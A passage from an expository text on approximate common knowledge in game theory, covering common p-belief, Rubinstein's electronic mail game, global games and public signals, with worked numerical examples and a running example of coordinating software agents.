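Small measurement errors can have a similar effect. In an example from Kajii and Morris's paper on common p-belief, two people each read a dial that runs from 0 to 1 and then starts again at 0. Their readings differ by at most a small amount ε. Some fact is false over a range of readings that is wide compared with ε. A person whose reading is at the edge of that range thinks the other's reading is about equally likely to be inside or outside it. If p is above one half, each further item on the list of beliefs rules out another strip of readings on either side of the range, of width ε(2p − 1). With p =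 0.75 and ε = 0.001, no readings are left after about a thousand items. If the readings always matched exactly, the fact would be common p-belief whenever it was true.

These examples show that a high probability isn't enough by itself when r is above one half. The agents may still have common r-belief if their information has the right structure. The generals, for example, have common 0.9-belief whenever their single messenger gets through.

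Independent information also allows high common p-belief. Suppose each end works with probability 0.995, independently of the other, and each agent has tested only its own. Both ends then work about 99% of the time, as before. When they do, each agent is 99.5% sure that the other's end works, so the event that both work is 0.995-evident. In the numbered states, by contrast, agent 2's observations can make it doubt that agent 1's end works, and agent 1 knows this. Kajii and Morris find that strict equilibria survive a small enough doubt about payoffs if the agents' information is independent or if the number of possible states is limited.

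### Agreement between opinions

Aumann's agreement theorem also has an approximate version. Monderer and Samet showed that if two people's current probabilities for an event are only common p-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) lowered this bound to 1 − p and gave an example that reaches it. Common 0.95-belief therefore allows a disagreement of up to five percentage points.

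A weaker notion is enough to limit disagreement. An event is weak common p-belief if it is common p-belief given what people have observed, or would be if they ignored some of it. Any event with probability at least p qualifies, including the good conditions in the numbered states. Morris proves that disagreement is at most 2(1 − p) under this notion. If someone would give an event 70% after any of several observations, they would still give it 70% after forgetting which one they made. But forgetting can change which action is best, so the weaker notion isn't enough for coordination.

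*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves similar limits for observations that can vary continuously. Its measure of approximate common knowledge can be converted into weak common p-belief and back, with some loss of precision.

### Whether everyday common knowledge was always common p-belief

People often call something common knowledge without being completely certain that everybody else knows it. Perhaps they have always meant common p-belief, with p depending on the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more cautiously describes approximate notions as more plausible models for cases where strict common knowledge seems impossible.

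The argument works well for the student who announces that the instructor will be late. Strictly speaking, the announcement isn't common knowledge if anyone thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody was wearing headphones. But if each student who hears it is at least 95% sure that everybody else did, then "everyone heard" is 0.95-evident. That may be enough if the students want to go for coffee together, but not if anyone who leaves alone will fail the course. People ordinarily take more care to confirm a plan when more depends on it.

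Common p-belief is often easier to get than common knowledge, which is one reason not to treat the terms as synonyms. In a textbook account, common knowledge requires a public event, but the generals got common 0.9-belief from one private message. Anyone who thinks they need a public event may communicate more than the task requires.

Beliefs also don't combine the way knowledge does. When ten facts are each common knowledge, it is also common knowledge that all ten are true, but two agents with common 0.95-belief in each fact may give only a 50% chance to all ten being true. Common p-belief seems to capture what people need from common knowledge for a single joint action. If a plan depends on many separate facts, though, the agents have to check their belief in all of them together.

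## The electronic mail game

The two generals could never attack because they insisted on a guarantee that neither would attack alone. Players who accept some risk, like the agents in the Act/Wait game, can also fail to act. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which the players' machines may exchange dozens of messages confirming that a risky joint action would benefit both players, yet both still choose the safe action.

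### How the game works

Suppose the new version of the record format works with probability one half. Agent 1 finds out whether it does, but agent 2 can't check. If it works, agent 1's machine sends a message to agent 2's machine. If it doesn't, neither machine sends anything. Each machine automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, so the exchange continues until a message goes missing. Each message goes missing with probability e, independently of the others. At the end, each agent sees how many messages its own machine sent, then chooses Act or Wait.

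When the version works, the machines send an average of 1/e messages, or 100 if e is 0.01. The agents don't control the exchange, which has no maximum length.

Rubinstein's payoffs differ slightly from those of the Act/Wait game. Two players who both take the risky action in bad conditions lose nothing, so always taking it is also an equilibrium. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) uses a later variant that, like the Act/Wait game, penalizes the risky action in bad conditions, which removes the extra equilibrium.

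### Why both agents wait

Suppose an agent's machine sent a message and got no reply. Either the message went missing, which has probability e, or it arrived and the reply went missing, which has probability (1 − e)e. The probability that the message itself went missing is therefore

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e).

This probability is more than one half for any positive e, because a reply can go missing only if the original message got through. It is 10/19, or about 0.526, with e = 0.1, and about 0.503 with e = 0.01. It gets closer to one half as the machines become more reliable.

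With e = 0.1, for example, this belief rules out acting after any number of messages in the high-risk version of the game, where the required confidence q is 0.75.

1. If agent 1's machine sent nothing, agent 1 knows that the new version is faulty, and waits.
2. If agent 2's machine sent nothing, either the new version is faulty (probability 0.5) or it works and the first message went missing (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Agent 2 gives only a 1/11 chance to the version working, and waits.
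3. If agent 1's machine sent one message, agent 1 thinks it 52.6% likely that agent 2 received nothing, in which case agent 2 waits (step 2). The chance of success is at most 47.4%, so agent 1 waits.
4. If agent 2's machine sent one message, agent 2 thinks it 52.6% likely that this message went missing. Agent 1's machine would then have sent only one, so agent 1 would wait (step 3). Agent 2 waits too.

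The same argument covers two messages, then three, and so on for any number. It works whenever q is at least one half, since the chance of success never exceeds (1 − e)/(2 − e). *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari 2022) gives the calculation for a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, where q is 2/3. With these payoffs, a player who acted after getting no reply would lose more than 1 on average, no matter how many messages had been exchanged.

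Rubinstein found his own result hard to accept. Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, quote his question: "What would you do if the number on your screen is 17?" By then both players know that they would gain by both taking the risky action, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels. If no message could go missing, this would become common knowledge and both could act. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, makes this possible by assuming that each message takes half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many can arrive in a finite time. The players' best expected payoff therefore drops suddenly when e, the probability that a message is lost, changes from zero to any small positive number.

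Common p-belief explains the drop. Morris and Shin show that with unlimited replies it is never common p-belief that conditions are good, for any p of one half or more. Each message that arrives adds one more level of belief, but the next level is still missing.

### The low-risk version

With q = 0.25, the induction stops at step 3. Suppose agent 2 acts whenever it has received at least one message. If agent 1 has sent one message and received no reply, it thinks there is a 47.4% chance that agent 2 received the message, which is more than enough for agent 1 to act. So agent 1 can act whenever the new version works. Agent 2 knows this, so once it has received one message, it is certain that acting will succeed. When the new version works, both act 90% of the time.

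This equilibrium requires (1 − e)/(2 − e) to be at least q. With q = 0.25, that holds as long as the channel loses no more than two thirds of messages. The low-risk agents can therefore succeed even when most messages are lost, while the high-risk agents fail even when only one in a million is.

### Putting a limit on the replies

Suppose both agents know that the machines will send at most one message. If the message arrives, the agents have common (1 − e)-belief that the new version works, as the generals did with their single messenger. Agent 1 doesn't expect a reply, so silence gives it no reason to doubt that the message arrived. With e = 0.1, both agents can act in the high-risk version.

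The agents can also coordinate with a limit of two messages. Agent 2 knows that its confirmation is the last message, so it is 90% sure that the confirmation arrived and acts. Agent 1 acts if it receives the confirmation. In general, when the last permitted message arrives, its receiver is certain that it arrived and its sender is (1 − e) sure, so the arrival is a (1 − e)-evident event.

But higher limits make joint action less likely, because in the high-risk version both agents act only if every message arrives. The table gives the chance of this when the new version works.

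| Most messages the machines can send | Both act, e = 0.1 | Both act, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 100 | Less than 0.001 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

The last row gives Rubinstein's result. With no last message, an agent can never disregard silence. In the low-risk version, the limit makes no difference because the first message is enough.

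The agents may disagree about the best limit on messages. *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher, 2007) shows that the informed player does best with a message and one confirmation, while the other does best with the message alone. Each wants the other to run the risk of acting alone. In the high-risk version of the game with e = 0.1, when the new version works, a limit of one gives agent 1 an expected payoff of 0.6 and agent 2 an expected payoff of 0.9. A limit of two gives them 0.81 and 0.54.

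Contract law has a similar device, the postal acceptance rule, under which a person who accepts an offer by letter is bound as soon as they post it. As de Jaegher explains, the rule seems to reflect a fear that the parties would otherwise demand endless acknowledgements and no contract would ever become valid.

A mediator who knows whether the new version works could also replace the exchange. Suppose the mediator sends each agent one message, and each message goes missing with probability 0.1. An agent that gets its message is 90% sure that the other got one too, so both can act in the high-risk version. When the new version works, both act 81% of the time, less often than with a single message from agent 1, but each agent runs the same risk of acting alone.

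These remedies supply enough shared belief for a choice between two actions. Agents that have to match on a continuous scale may need more. In an example from Morris and Shin, two friends want to meet somewhere along a street, preferably at the open-air bar at one end if it's dry and at the restaurant at the other end if it's wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. Both lose by the square of the distance between them, so each picks an average of the other's dry-day and wet-day spots, weighted by how likely each is. Each person's two spots must then be closer together than the other's, unless all the spots are the same. They can't both be closer together, so the friends go to the same place whatever the weather. This holds however accurate the forecast is, unless it is perfect.

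### Agents that follow a rule

Always waiting is a poor policy for the pair, even with unlimited replies. Morris and Shin ask which rule would be best for the two generals if they could be relied on to follow it. When messages rarely go missing, the best rule is for the first general to attack whenever conditions are good and for the second to attack if he has received at least one message. In the high-risk version of the game with e = 0.1, agent 1's expected payoff under this rule is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 when the new version works.

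Agent 1 would choose to commit to this rule in advance. But if its message gets no reply, its expected payoff from acting falls to (9 × 1 − 10 × 3)/19, or about −1.1. A self-interested agent would then wait. Agent 2 can foresee this, so it has a reason to wait for a second message before acting, and the induction begins again.

Morris and Shin conclude that the failure occurs only if the players can't commit themselves before the messages go out and each cares more about its own losses than the other's. In the high-risk version, sharing the loss would lower the required confidence to about 0.43. The agents' confidence of 0.474 would then be enough for them to act without any commitment.

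They find the same contrast when messages always arrive but may take either no time or ε seconds, with equal probability. Generals who follow orders can still attack within ε seconds of each other. Self-interested generals never attack if they lose more each second they attack alone than they gain each second they attack together. The first general wants to wait ε seconds longer after sending the message than the second waits after receiving it, to be sure that he won't be alone. The second wants to wait as long after receiving it as the first waits after sending it, and no pair of delays satisfies both.

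An operator who controls both agents can give them a rule, but agent 1 must still follow it when it has heard nothing back and thinks the other agent will probably wait.

### Messages the players choose to send

People don't usually confirm messages automatically, and sending and reading them takes effort. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) adds both features to the game. The resulting game has an equilibrium in which the informed player sends one message and both players take the risky action if it arrives. It also has an equilibrium in which players ignore messages, and others with longer exchanges. The equilibrium in which players ignore messages fails a test of evolutionary stability, which checks whether a population using one strategy could resist a few newcomers using another. The equilibria with longer exchanges pass.

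Players can get stuck with a custom of exchanging more messages than they need. If agent 2 will act only after a third message, agent 1 has a reason to want a fourth. De Jaegher finds that such a custom depends on each message proving that the previous one arrived. If a player can send "OK" without having received anything, only two kinds of exchange survive standard tests of whether the players' threats and beliefs are reasonable: a single message, or a message and one confirmation.

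The argument is about how to treat an unexpected "OK". Suppose the custom is three messages, and agent 2 receives the third without having received the first or sent the second. Agent 2 should conclude that agent 1 means to act, because sending the message lowered agent 1's payoff and would be pointless if agent 1 meant to wait. Agent 2 should therefore act too, rather than treat the message as cheating and wait. Agent 1 then no longer has to wait for agent 2's confirmation before sending the "third" message, and the custom collapses. This reasoning would be less convincing if an agent could gain by luring the other into acting alone.

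Voluntary messages thus make joint action possible but don't guarantee it. Morris (2002), however, suggests in *Faulty Communication* that the coordination failure may persist even when players decide whether to communicate.

### Players who stop counting

The induction also requires the players to distinguish 17 messages from 18, and to reason all the way back to zero. Dulleck studies players who skip some steps because they can't tell neighbouring message counts apart. This limitation can restore an equilibrium in which the players respond to messages, and their expected payoff no longer drops suddenly when e becomes positive.

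For example, suppose agent 1 notices only whether its machine sent none, one, two, or "three or more" messages. When it sees "three or more", the chance that agent 2's machine sent only two is just e, because that happens only if agent 1's third message was lost. If agent 2 acts after sending three or more, agent 1 is 90% sure of success. Agent 2, having sent three, knows that agent 1 sees "three or more" and will act. Treating three messages and three hundred alike in effect limits the exchange, but it helps only if the other agent knows or expects that the first agent does this.

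### Doubts about rationality

Lederman blames the induction's assumption that the agents have common belief in rationality. Step 3 requires agent 1 to be sure that agent 2 is rational, meaning that agent 2 chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff. Step 4 requires agent 2 to be sure that agent 1 is sure of this, and so on. Real agents can be rational without having this common belief.

To show that this matters, Lederman describes four types of player. The labels here are informal.

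| Type | What it believes about the other agent | Acts after sending |
|---|---|---|
| Rash agent 1 | Certainly suspicious | 1 or more |
| Suspicious agent 2 | 60% rash, 40% careful | 1 or more |
| Careful agent 1 | 60% suspicious, 40% trusting | 2 or more |
| Trusting agent 2 | Certainly careful | 2 or more |

Only the rash type is irrational, because it acts after one message when the odds are against it. After sending one message, the suspicious type puts the chance that agent 1 acts at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.474, or 79%. The careful type gets the same figure after two messages. This is above the 2/3 confidence that Lederman's stakes require, and it is also enough in the high-risk version. If the actual agents are careful and trusting, both are rational, each is certain that the other is rational, and they act together once each has sent two messages. Lederman extends the model so that the doubt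 about rationality appears only at a much higher level of belief.

The doubt still has to be large. The rational type that acts after the fewest messages thinks it 52.6% likely that the other agent has reached only an earlier point in the exchange, where only a rash type would act. To be 75% confident that the other agent will act, it must think that agent at least 52.5% likely to be rash. So in the high-risk version, some type has to think rashness more likely than not, even if the actual agents only suspect each other of suspecting rashness. If q were barely above one half and messages were reliable, a slight suspicion would be enough.

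Takamiya and Tanaka show that rational players can coordinate on the risky action only if their shared knowledge of the payoffs is deeper than their shared knowledge of each other's rationality. In some models this condition is also sufficient. Players with deeper shared knowledge of each other's rationality may therefore need more messages before they can take the risky action, and if their rationality is common knowledge, no number of messages is enough.

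One could object that the puzzle returns if we stipulate common belief in rationality. Lederman accepts that such players would never act, but doesn't find this troubling, because our intuition that 17 messages are enough is about ordinary people. This reply may apply less well to AI agents, because two copies of the same model, each told that the other is a copy, could come closer to common belief in rationality than two strangers would.

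Lederman takes the game as evidence against common knowledge assumptions, and cites experiments in which people often take the risky action after only a few messages. Morris (2002), in *Coordination, Communication, and Common Knowledge*, argues instead that such puzzles help explain how people coordinate under uncertainty. Both could be right, because people rarely reason through 17 steps, but a single step may well be enough to make someone hesitate when they have invited a colleague to share a risk and heard nothing back.

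### Larger groups and more realistic channels

*Faulty Communication* shows that the coordination failure in Rubinstein's game also occurs when messages have more realistic timing, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once.

In larger groups, however, extra confirmations can be useful. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial long communication in the multiplayer electronic mail game*, finds equilibria in which players need only a few of the confirmations available to them. Making more available can then make joint action possible where it wasn't before. Coles and Shorrer (2012), in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, show that players may also be able to act after some minimum number of confirmations if messages tend to arrive or fail together. Without this correlation, a player who is missing a confirmation may not know whose message failed.

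Morris and Shin agree that generals would be foolish to rely on endless confirmations when one message would do. But they take the game seriously because decision-makers often can't choose how information reaches them. They note that two players who exchange no messages, but each measure the same conditions with a small error, face the same consequences as players who rely on endless confirmations.

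## Global games: how private information selects an outcome

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied coordination games in which players send no messages and each sees the underlying conditions through a private signal with a small error. They called these global games. They proved that with two players and two actions, when the errors are very small, each player has only one reasonable choice, and these choices lead to the risk-dominant outcome.

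### The investment game

In the standard example, two players decide whether to invest in a shared project. Not investing pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other player invests too and θ − 1 if not, where θ measures how good conditions are. An investor gains θ or loses 1 − θ, so the required confidence that the other player will invest is 1 − θ. At θ = 0.4, for example, a player should invest only if the other is at least 60% likely to invest.

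Suppose first that both players know θ. If θ is above 1, each player does best to invest even if the other does not. If θ is below 0, investing loses money even when both do it. Between 0 and 1, "both invest" and "neither invests" are both equilibria. The players could also share a threshold strategy, investing only when θ is above a fixed value. Any value from 0 to 1 would work. For example, if one player switches to investing at 0.3, the other does best to switch there too.

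Now suppose that each player sees only a private signal, equal to θ plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Before seeing their signals, the players consider every value of θ equally likely. A player with signal x then expects θ to be x. She also expects the other player's signal to be x, with a standard deviation of σ√2 because both signals contain an error.

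### Working inwards from both ends

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, start from the signals at which one action is best whatever the other player does.

1. A player with a signal below 0 expects to lose by investing, even if the other invests. A player with a signal above 1 expects to gain, even alone.
2. Now take a player whose signal is just above 0. She thinks the other's signal is about as likely to be below 0 as above it, and a player with a signal below 0 doesn't invest. So the other invests with a probability of at most about one half, when she needs almost complete confidence. She doesn't invest either.
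3. In general, if nobody invests on a signal below k, a player with signal x expects at most x minus the probability that the other's signal is below k. With σ = 0.1 and k = 0, this is negative for every signal below 0.15. Nobody invests below 0.15, which becomes the new k.
4. The same reasoning works downwards from 1. A player whose signal is just below 1 thinks the other is at least about 50% likely to invest, and needs hardly any confidence, so she invests.

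With σ = 0.1, the first six rounds give these limits.

| Round | Nobody invests below | Everybody invests above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

By the twentieth round, both limits are within 0.002 of 0.5, and with further rounds they converge to it. The only strategy left is to invest when the signal is above 0.5 and not when it is below. Smaller errors make each round's step smaller, but the limits still converge to 0.5. With no errors, the argument would stop after the first round, because a player who saw 0.01 would be certain that the other had also seen 0.01.

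### The player at the threshold

If we already know that both players use the same threshold, we can find it in a shorter way. A player whose signal x is exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between investing and not investing. The other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below hers, so he is equally likely to invest or not. Her expected payoff from investing is therefore x − ½, which must be 0 for her to be indifferent, so the threshold is ½.

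The noise selects the risk-dominant outcome because it gives the player at the threshold the even odds that define risk dominance. Most players are much more certain about what the other will do. With σ = 0.01, a player who sees 0.6 is practically certain the other will invest, but she would make the same choice if she treated the other's decision as a coin toss. Players can therefore follow the equilibrium by assuming even odds, without going through twenty rounds of reasoning.

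The assumption that every value of θ is equally likely isn't essential. Morris and Shin show that any smooth prior gives nearly the same threshold when the errors are small enough, because a very accurate signal outweighs whatever the players believed before.

When θ is between 0 and one half, neither player invests, although both would gain if both did and, when the errors in their signals are small, both are almost sure of this. Talking might help. Morris and Shin add a small payoff δ that each player receives if the other invests. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both report their signals truthfully and invest whenever this is best for the pair. If δ is positive, a player who doesn't mean to invest still wants the other to, so her report can't be fully trusted and they can't achieve the best outcome. Partly informative talk may still improve on silence.

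### The link to common p-belief

Suppose σ is 0.006 and both players see a signal of 0.4. Each is more than 99% sure that θ is at least 0.2. Each is also more than 99% sure that both are this sure, and so on for ten levels. Yet neither invests in the global game, though both could if it were common knowledge that θ was at least 0.2.

The eleventh level is missing because each further level rules out more signals, as with the two people reading a dial. For 99% confidence, each level requires a signal about 0.02 higher than the previous level did, so no signal is high enough for all of them. The same happens at any confidence level p above one half. When p is one half or less, a player whose own signal is just high enough is already confident enough that the other player's is too. Private signals with small errors can therefore produce common p-belief only for p up to 0.5.

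Morris, Rob and Shin (1995) introduced a measure of how much shared belief an outcome needs. An outcome is p-dominant if each player's part in it is best whenever she thinks the others will play theirs with probability at least p. If an outcome is p-dominant and the payoffs are common p-belief, some equilibrium produces that outcome. In the investment game, "both invest" is p-dominant when p is at least 1 − θ, and "neither invests" when p is at least θ. At θ = 0.4, investing needs common 0.6-belief, which the signals can't create, while not investing needs only common 0.4-belief. At θ = 0.6, these requirements are reversed. Unless θ is exactly one half, the signals create enough shared belief only for the outcome that needs common p-belief with p below 0.5.

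Kajii and Morris's bound for required confidence below one half supports the same outcome, however the players' information is structured. The outcome that a global game selects therefore doesn't depend on the errors being normally distributed.

### Larger groups

Suppose there are many players and the payoff from investing is θ − 1 plus the share of the others who invest. A player learns about θ from her signal, but not how her signal ranks among everyone's, so she considers every rank equally likely. If everyone uses the same threshold and her signal is exactly at it, the others who invest are those with higher signals. She therefore considers every share from none to all equally likely and expects half of the others to invest on average, which makes the threshold one half again.

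A project is harder to start if it needs every player to invest. If investing yields θ when all n players invest and θ − 1 otherwise, a player at the threshold assigns a probability of only 1/n to everyone investing. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/n, or 0.5 for two players and 0.9 for ten. Ten players invest only when each needs less than 0.1 confidence that all the others will invest, which is the same limit as in the common p-belief guarantee for larger groups.

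Economists have used this method mostly for financial crises. In one of Morris and Shin's examples, lenders decide whether to leave their money in a project, which survives if the share who withdraw is below some level s. A lender who stays gets 1 if the project survives and nothing if it fails, while a lender who withdraws gets collateral worth c. The lender at the threshold considers every share of withdrawals equally likely, so she puts the probability of survival at s and stays if s is above c. Raising the collateral from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore causes projects with s between 0.3 and 0.5 to fail. More collateral compensates lenders better for failure but also makes withdrawing more attractive. When collateral is low, the second effect can be larger, so raising it can lower the value of the debt. Similarly, a safer fallback for those who wait makes any joint action harder.

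Speculators who might attack a currency face a similar choice. In Morris and Shin's model, when signals are very accurate, extra central bank reserves prevent attacks only by changing what speculators expect of each other, because the bank never needs the extra reserves to defeat an attack. In *Multiple equilibria?*, Anand and König (2026) recommend that policymakers use global games to judge when liquidity support or disclosure rules would make a financial system more stable.

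The method is less decisive for more complicated games. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that when each player's incentive to choose a higher action rises with the others' actions, a single outcome remains as the noise vanishes, for any number of players and actions. But which one remains can depend on how the errors are distributed. This can happen with three players whose payoffs differ, or with two players who have four actions each, but not when all players have the same two actions and identical payoffs, even if some have much more accurate signals than others.

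### Adding a public signal

Now suppose the players also see a public signal y, such as an official forecast, whose error has standard deviation τ. Each player combines y with her private signal into an estimate of θ, giving more weight to the more accurate one, and invests if the estimate is above a threshold. Morris and Shin show that there is a single equilibrium for every value of y if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

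If the left-hand side is larger, some values of y allow several equilibria. When private signals are much more accurate than the public one, the condition for uniqueness is roughly σ ≤ 3.5τ². Because τ is squared, halving the error in the public signal reduces the largest private error that keeps the outcome unique to about a quarter.

| Standard deviation of the public signal's error (τ) | Largest private standard deviation (σ) that guarantees a single equilibrium |
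|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 0.00035 |

A strong public signal makes several outcomes possible again because the player at the threshold no longer thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not. For example, if τ = 0.1, y = 0.5 and σ = 0.043, which is slightly too large for a unique equilibrium, then thresholds of 0.11, 0.5 and 0.89 are all equilibria. When the threshold is 0.11, a player whose estimate is 0.11 expects the other's private signal to be about that low, but she also expects the public signal to pull the other's estimate up towards 0.5. She thinks there is an 89% chance that the other's estimate is above 0.11, which is the confidence she needs to invest. When the threshold is 0.89, the public signal pulls the other's estimate down, so a player at the threshold thinks there is only an 11% chance that it is above 0.89, which is the confidence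 she needs at that threshold.

Even when the outcome is unique, the public signal can matter much more than its accuracy suggests. With τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.03, it gets about 8% of the weight in each player's estimate. But if y is 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and if y is 0.6, it falls to 0.18. When y is 0.4, a player who is fairly sure that θ is 0.55 would refuse to invest, although investing is risk-dominant, because she expects the low public signal to discourage the other player. Morris and Shin call this the publicity multiplier. With these numbers and y near 0.5, a fall of 0.01 in the public signal raises the private signal a player needs by 0.07, which is 78 times the rise that would offset the fall's effect on her estimate.

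They cite a study of advertising by Chwe (1998) as indirect evidence. Viewers of the Super Bowl know that millions of others are watching the same advertisements. Chwe found that advertisers of products whose appeal depends on who else buys them, such as computers or beer, pay more per viewer for large audiences like this, but advertisers of products such as batteries do not.

Players' own behaviour can also create public signals. Market prices reflect what traders privately know, so more accurate private signals lead to more accurate prices. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, acknowledge that this effect can violate the condition for a single outcome, which requires public information to stay imprecise while private information improves.

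### When public information does harm

Accurate public information can allow several outcomes. It can also make everyone worse off on average, as in a model that Morris and Shin described in 2002. Each player chooses a number and wants it to be close to both θ and the other players' numbers, with weight 1 − r on the first aim and r on the second. Only closeness to θ affects the group's welfare, because the payoffs for being closer to the others than average cancel out across players.

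Let α be the precision of the public signal, meaning one divided by the variance of its error, and β the precision of each private signal. A player who only wanted to estimate θ would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, players give it a weight of α/(α + β(1 − r)), which is higher because it also helps them predict each other. They all copy the same public error, and the average squared distance from θ becomes

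(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))².

The table shows the effect when r is 0.75 and β is 1.

| Public precision as a multiple of private precision | Weight on the public signal | Average squared distance from θ |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

A public signal therefore helps only if it is precise enough, and a poor one is worse than none. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model supports transparency. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if players care more about matching each other than about θ, and if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as a private one. Svensson thought a central bank's signal was unlikely to be that imprecise, because the bank should know at least as much about the economy as a typical individual. Any public signal at least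 as precise as the private ones is better than no public signal, whatever the value of r.

Svensson seems right about the usual case, but the one-eighth limit applies to small improvements in an existing signal. The threshold is higher when an authority must either publish what it has or say nothing. With r = 0.75, publishing helps only if the public signal is more than half as precise as the private ones, and with r close to 1 it has to be nearly as precise. The model also leaves out the main benefit of public information in the Act/Wait game, where matching benefits the group as well as each player.

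### Whether the selection depends on the noise

The main objection to global games is that other small departures from common knowledge select other outcomes. Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* illustrates this with two versions of the electronic mail game. In both, half of all messages are lost, so a player who gets no reply thinks there is a 2/3 chance that her last message was lost.

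In the first version, θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4. Player 1 sees its value, and the machines exchange messages only if it is 0.4. By the usual induction, neither player invests, no matter how many messages the machines exchange.

The second version replaces −0.4 with 1.2, where investing is best whatever the other player does. If player 2 hears nothing, she thinks it 2/3 likely that θ is 1.2 and player 1 is investing, so she invests. If player 1 has sent one message and received no reply, she thinks it 2/3 likely that player 2 heard nothing and is investing. At θ = 0.4 she needs to be only 60% confident that player 2 is investing, so she invests too. The same induction now makes both players invest after any number of messages. After 17 messages, the players in either version know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels. But they invest only in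 the second version, because the versions differ in the other possible value of θ, which both players have ruled out.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is general. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that could never be best. If an action is rationalizable in a situation with finitely many possible states of belief, there is another situation in which the players' beliefs are almost identical up to any chosen level, but that action is the only rationalizable one. The proof assumes richness, meaning that every action would be best under some possible payoffs, whatever the other players did. It starts with players who are certain of such payoffs, then adds players who expect to meet them, then players who expect to meet those, and so on.

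An observer who knows only the first few levels of the players' beliefs therefore can't rule out any rationalizable action. In the investment game with θ = 0.4, predicting the risk-dominant outcome, where neither player invests, is no safer than predicting the payoff-dominant one, where both do. Similarly, if public and private signals become exact together, at rates that keep the outcome unique, the players refuse to invest at θ = 0.4 when y is low enough and invest when it is high enough.

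One answer is to restrict which situations count as close to the original. Kajii and Morris require the original payoffs to be very likely before anybody observes anything. The version of the game where everybody invests doesn't meet this requirement, because θ had only a 50% chance of being 0.4. When it is met, small departures can still select the risk-dominant outcome but can't force players away from it. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this approach where there is an earlier stage with known probabilities, but think that in many situations players simply have beliefs. Two software agents that read the same instrument, with a documented error rate, have such a stage, but two rival companies guessing at each other's views probably don't.

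Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, instead questions the richness assumption, which drops every common knowledge assumption about payoffs at once. Penta argues that this is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. For example, if everybody knows that investing alone could never be best for a player, the chain of reasoning that makes everybody invest cannot start.

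### Beliefs about rank

In *Common belief foundations of global games*, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) give a third answer, which traces the selection to the rank beliefs that the noise produces. A player's rank belief is the probability she gives to her own payoff parameter being higher than her opponent's. They prove that only one action is rationalizable whenever the players are approximately certain of each other's rank beliefs, approximately certain that they are all certain of them, and so on. If each player thinks she is equally likely to be above or below the other, that action is the risk-dominant one.

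Noisy signals are just one way to produce such beliefs. This helps with a complaint discussed in Morris and Shin's 2007 draft, that nobody can say what the signals are in real life or how precise they are. In the draft's game, investing costs c and pays 1 if at least a share m of the players invest. If every player considers all ranks equally likely, a player at the threshold has a 1 − m chance of success. So when conditions alone don't determine the outcome, everybody invests if c + m is below 1 and nobody does if it is above. An observer needs to know how players think they rank relative to the others, but not how precise their signals are.

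The outcome is unique if rank beliefs are even, and also if players with higher signals expect to rank lower. Morris and Shin compare the second case to a student who gets a high score and concludes that the test was easy and that most of the class did better. The outcome may not be unique if a higher signal makes players sufficiently more confident of ranking above the others. A strong public signal, such as a forecast, has this effect because someone whose estimate is well below it expects others to be more optimistic, and someone well above it expects them to be less so.

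This answer doesn't refute Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem, since their constructions also describe possible beliefs. It replaces a general claim about small errors with the narrower, more easily assessed claim that players choose the risk-dominant action when they have no idea whether they are more or less optimistic than the other players.

In *Crises*, Morris and Yildiz (2019) examine when a player's rank belief, the probability she assigns to another player having a lower return than hers, is likely to be close to one half. In their model, each player's return from investing has a common part and an individual part. Very large changes are occasional in the common part and much rarer in the individual part. After a moderate fall in her return, a player suspects that she was unlucky and that others did better, so she may continue to invest because she expects them to. After a very large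 fall, she is sure that it hit everybody and can't tell whether she is worse off than the others. Her rank belief is then close to one half, and she invests only if investing is risk-dominant. At a return of 0.4, where investing is not risk-dominant, players could therefore continue to invest if the return had declined gradually, but would all stop if it had fallen there in a single large shock.

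## Shared belief in networks and over time

Each player in a global game has only one noisy private signal, whereas AI agents can often pool their findings or keep testing until they are almost certain of the facts. Whether they can then act together depends on how one agent's evidence is related to another's.

### Learning together from repeated signals

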